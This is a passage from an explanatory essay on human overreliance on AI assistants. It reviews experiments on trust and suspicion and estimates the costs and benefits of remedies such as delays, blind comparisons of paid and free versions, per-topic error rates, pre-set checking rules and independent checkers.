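Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to prevent overreliance. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments did so, and those who got ordinary advice from Llama still accepted more than half of its wrong answers when their trust was high. Making high-trust participants wait 10 seconds after the advice before giving a final answer to a science question reduced overreliance. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance when trust was low.

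Thinking first could also make people too attached to their own answers, as Ronayne and Sgroi's results on the sunk-cost fallacy suggest.

An assistant could go further and only ask questions. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel built one for students to discuss their feelings and decisions (*Trust by Design*, 2026). They tried it with four students and measured how much the students liked the experience, so its effect on overreliance is unknown.

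### When suspicion does more harm than good

Making users more suspicious can lead them to reject good advice, and the doctors' results suggest how much harm this could do. The AI was right in about 71% of cases, and the doctors in 74% when they answered alone. If the AI's errors were independent of the doctors', only the AI would be right in about 18 of every 100 cases, and only the doctor in about 21.

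Suppose a warning made trusting doctors behave like wary ones. They would reject 28 percentage points more of the correct advice and 18 points more of the wrong advice. In 100 cases, they would lose about five correct diagnoses and gain about four. This estimate is rough because the two differences come from different cut-offs for trust, and trust was not randomly assigned. But it shows how a warning could reduce overreliance and still leave patients slightly worse off.

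The bonuses for independent work in Holstein and colleagues' experiment had a similar drawback. A good remedy helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling the shopkeeper "AI can make mistakes" gives her a reason to doubt every answer, while a link to the current rule on vans lets her check whether this one is right.

The balance also depends on which mistake is worse. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning of a heart attack may do more harm than one who orders an unnecessary test. The shopkeeper overpays her tax if she rejects a valid deduction, but claiming an invalid one may bring a penalty on top of the tax she owes.

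### Remedies aimed at investment

The tested remedies target overreliance in general. Four others would address the effects of money, effort and attachment more directly. These four are inferred from the experiments on price, advice, customizing and co-creation, so their effect on how often users accept wrong answers is uncertain.

In a blind comparison, a user would put the same questions to the free and paid versions of an assistant and grade the answers without knowing which version gave them, so the price couldn't affect the grades. The questions need known answers, because otherwise the user may reward the more confident or better-written reply. If the paid version were right 90% of the time and the free one 80%, a reliable comparison would take about 200 questions. That is too many for most users, but a consumer organization could run the test and publish the results. The results would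 correct what people expect from the paid version, though the price might still influence them once they knew which version they were using.

Companies could also disclose error rates, but an overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose the assistant gives the shopkeeper 80 answers about letters, with one error, and 20 about tax, with four. The overall error rate is 5%. With the times used earlier, checking every answer takes 200 minutes and saves 240, a net gain of 40. Checking only the tax answers takes 40 minutes and saves 192, a net gain of 152. To choose the better plan, she needs the error rate for each kind of question.

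A subscriber also needs to know the net benefit, meaning how much better off the paid version leaves them after the fee. Suppose the free version makes seven errors in 100 answers and the paid version makes five. Avoiding two errors saves 120 minutes for someone who never checks, but only 24 minutes for someone who checks every answer, because they would have caught most of those errors anyway. The students in Hanaki and colleagues' second experiment responded to feedback about accuracy but not about earnings, which suggests that many users would overlook a figure for net benefit.

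Users could set their checking rules before they see an answer they would like to believe. A shopkeeper, for example, might decide to look up every tax rule, read every message before an agent sends it, and check one in ten of the remaining answers at random. She would follow these rules regardless of how much she had paid or how well the assistant had done that week. They would also stop her from abandoning a good assistant after one bad answer. In the Gemini experiment, people who felt more in control intended more strongly to fact-check, and written rules would at least let users see whether they followed through.

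Rules cannot make anyone check carefully, and a user who must approve 50 actions a day may soon approve them without reading. An employer could measure this by planting a few harmless errors and counting how many the staff catch. If they caught 80% in the first month and 40% in the sixth, their checks would be half as effective, even though they were still following the rule.

The last remedy is to have the answers checked by someone who did not buy or build the assistant, and so has no fee to justify and no instructions or text of their own to defend. People with no investment also accept many wrong answers, so the checker needs to know the subject and have reliable sources. The checker may also go easy on the assistant to avoid wasting a colleague's effort, since people in one sunk-cost experiment persisted more when a partner had done the work. It would help not to tell the checker who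 set up the assistant or what it cost.

An independent person can replace the buyer as the only checker without adding time, but a second check takes extra time. If the first check catches 80% of errors, it cuts a 5% error rate to 1%. When a missed error wastes an hour, a second check that independently catches 80% of the remaining errors saves an average of 0.48 minutes but takes 2 minutes. It saves time overall only if a missed error wastes more than 250 minutes, or just over four hours, as a serious mistake in a tax return easily could.
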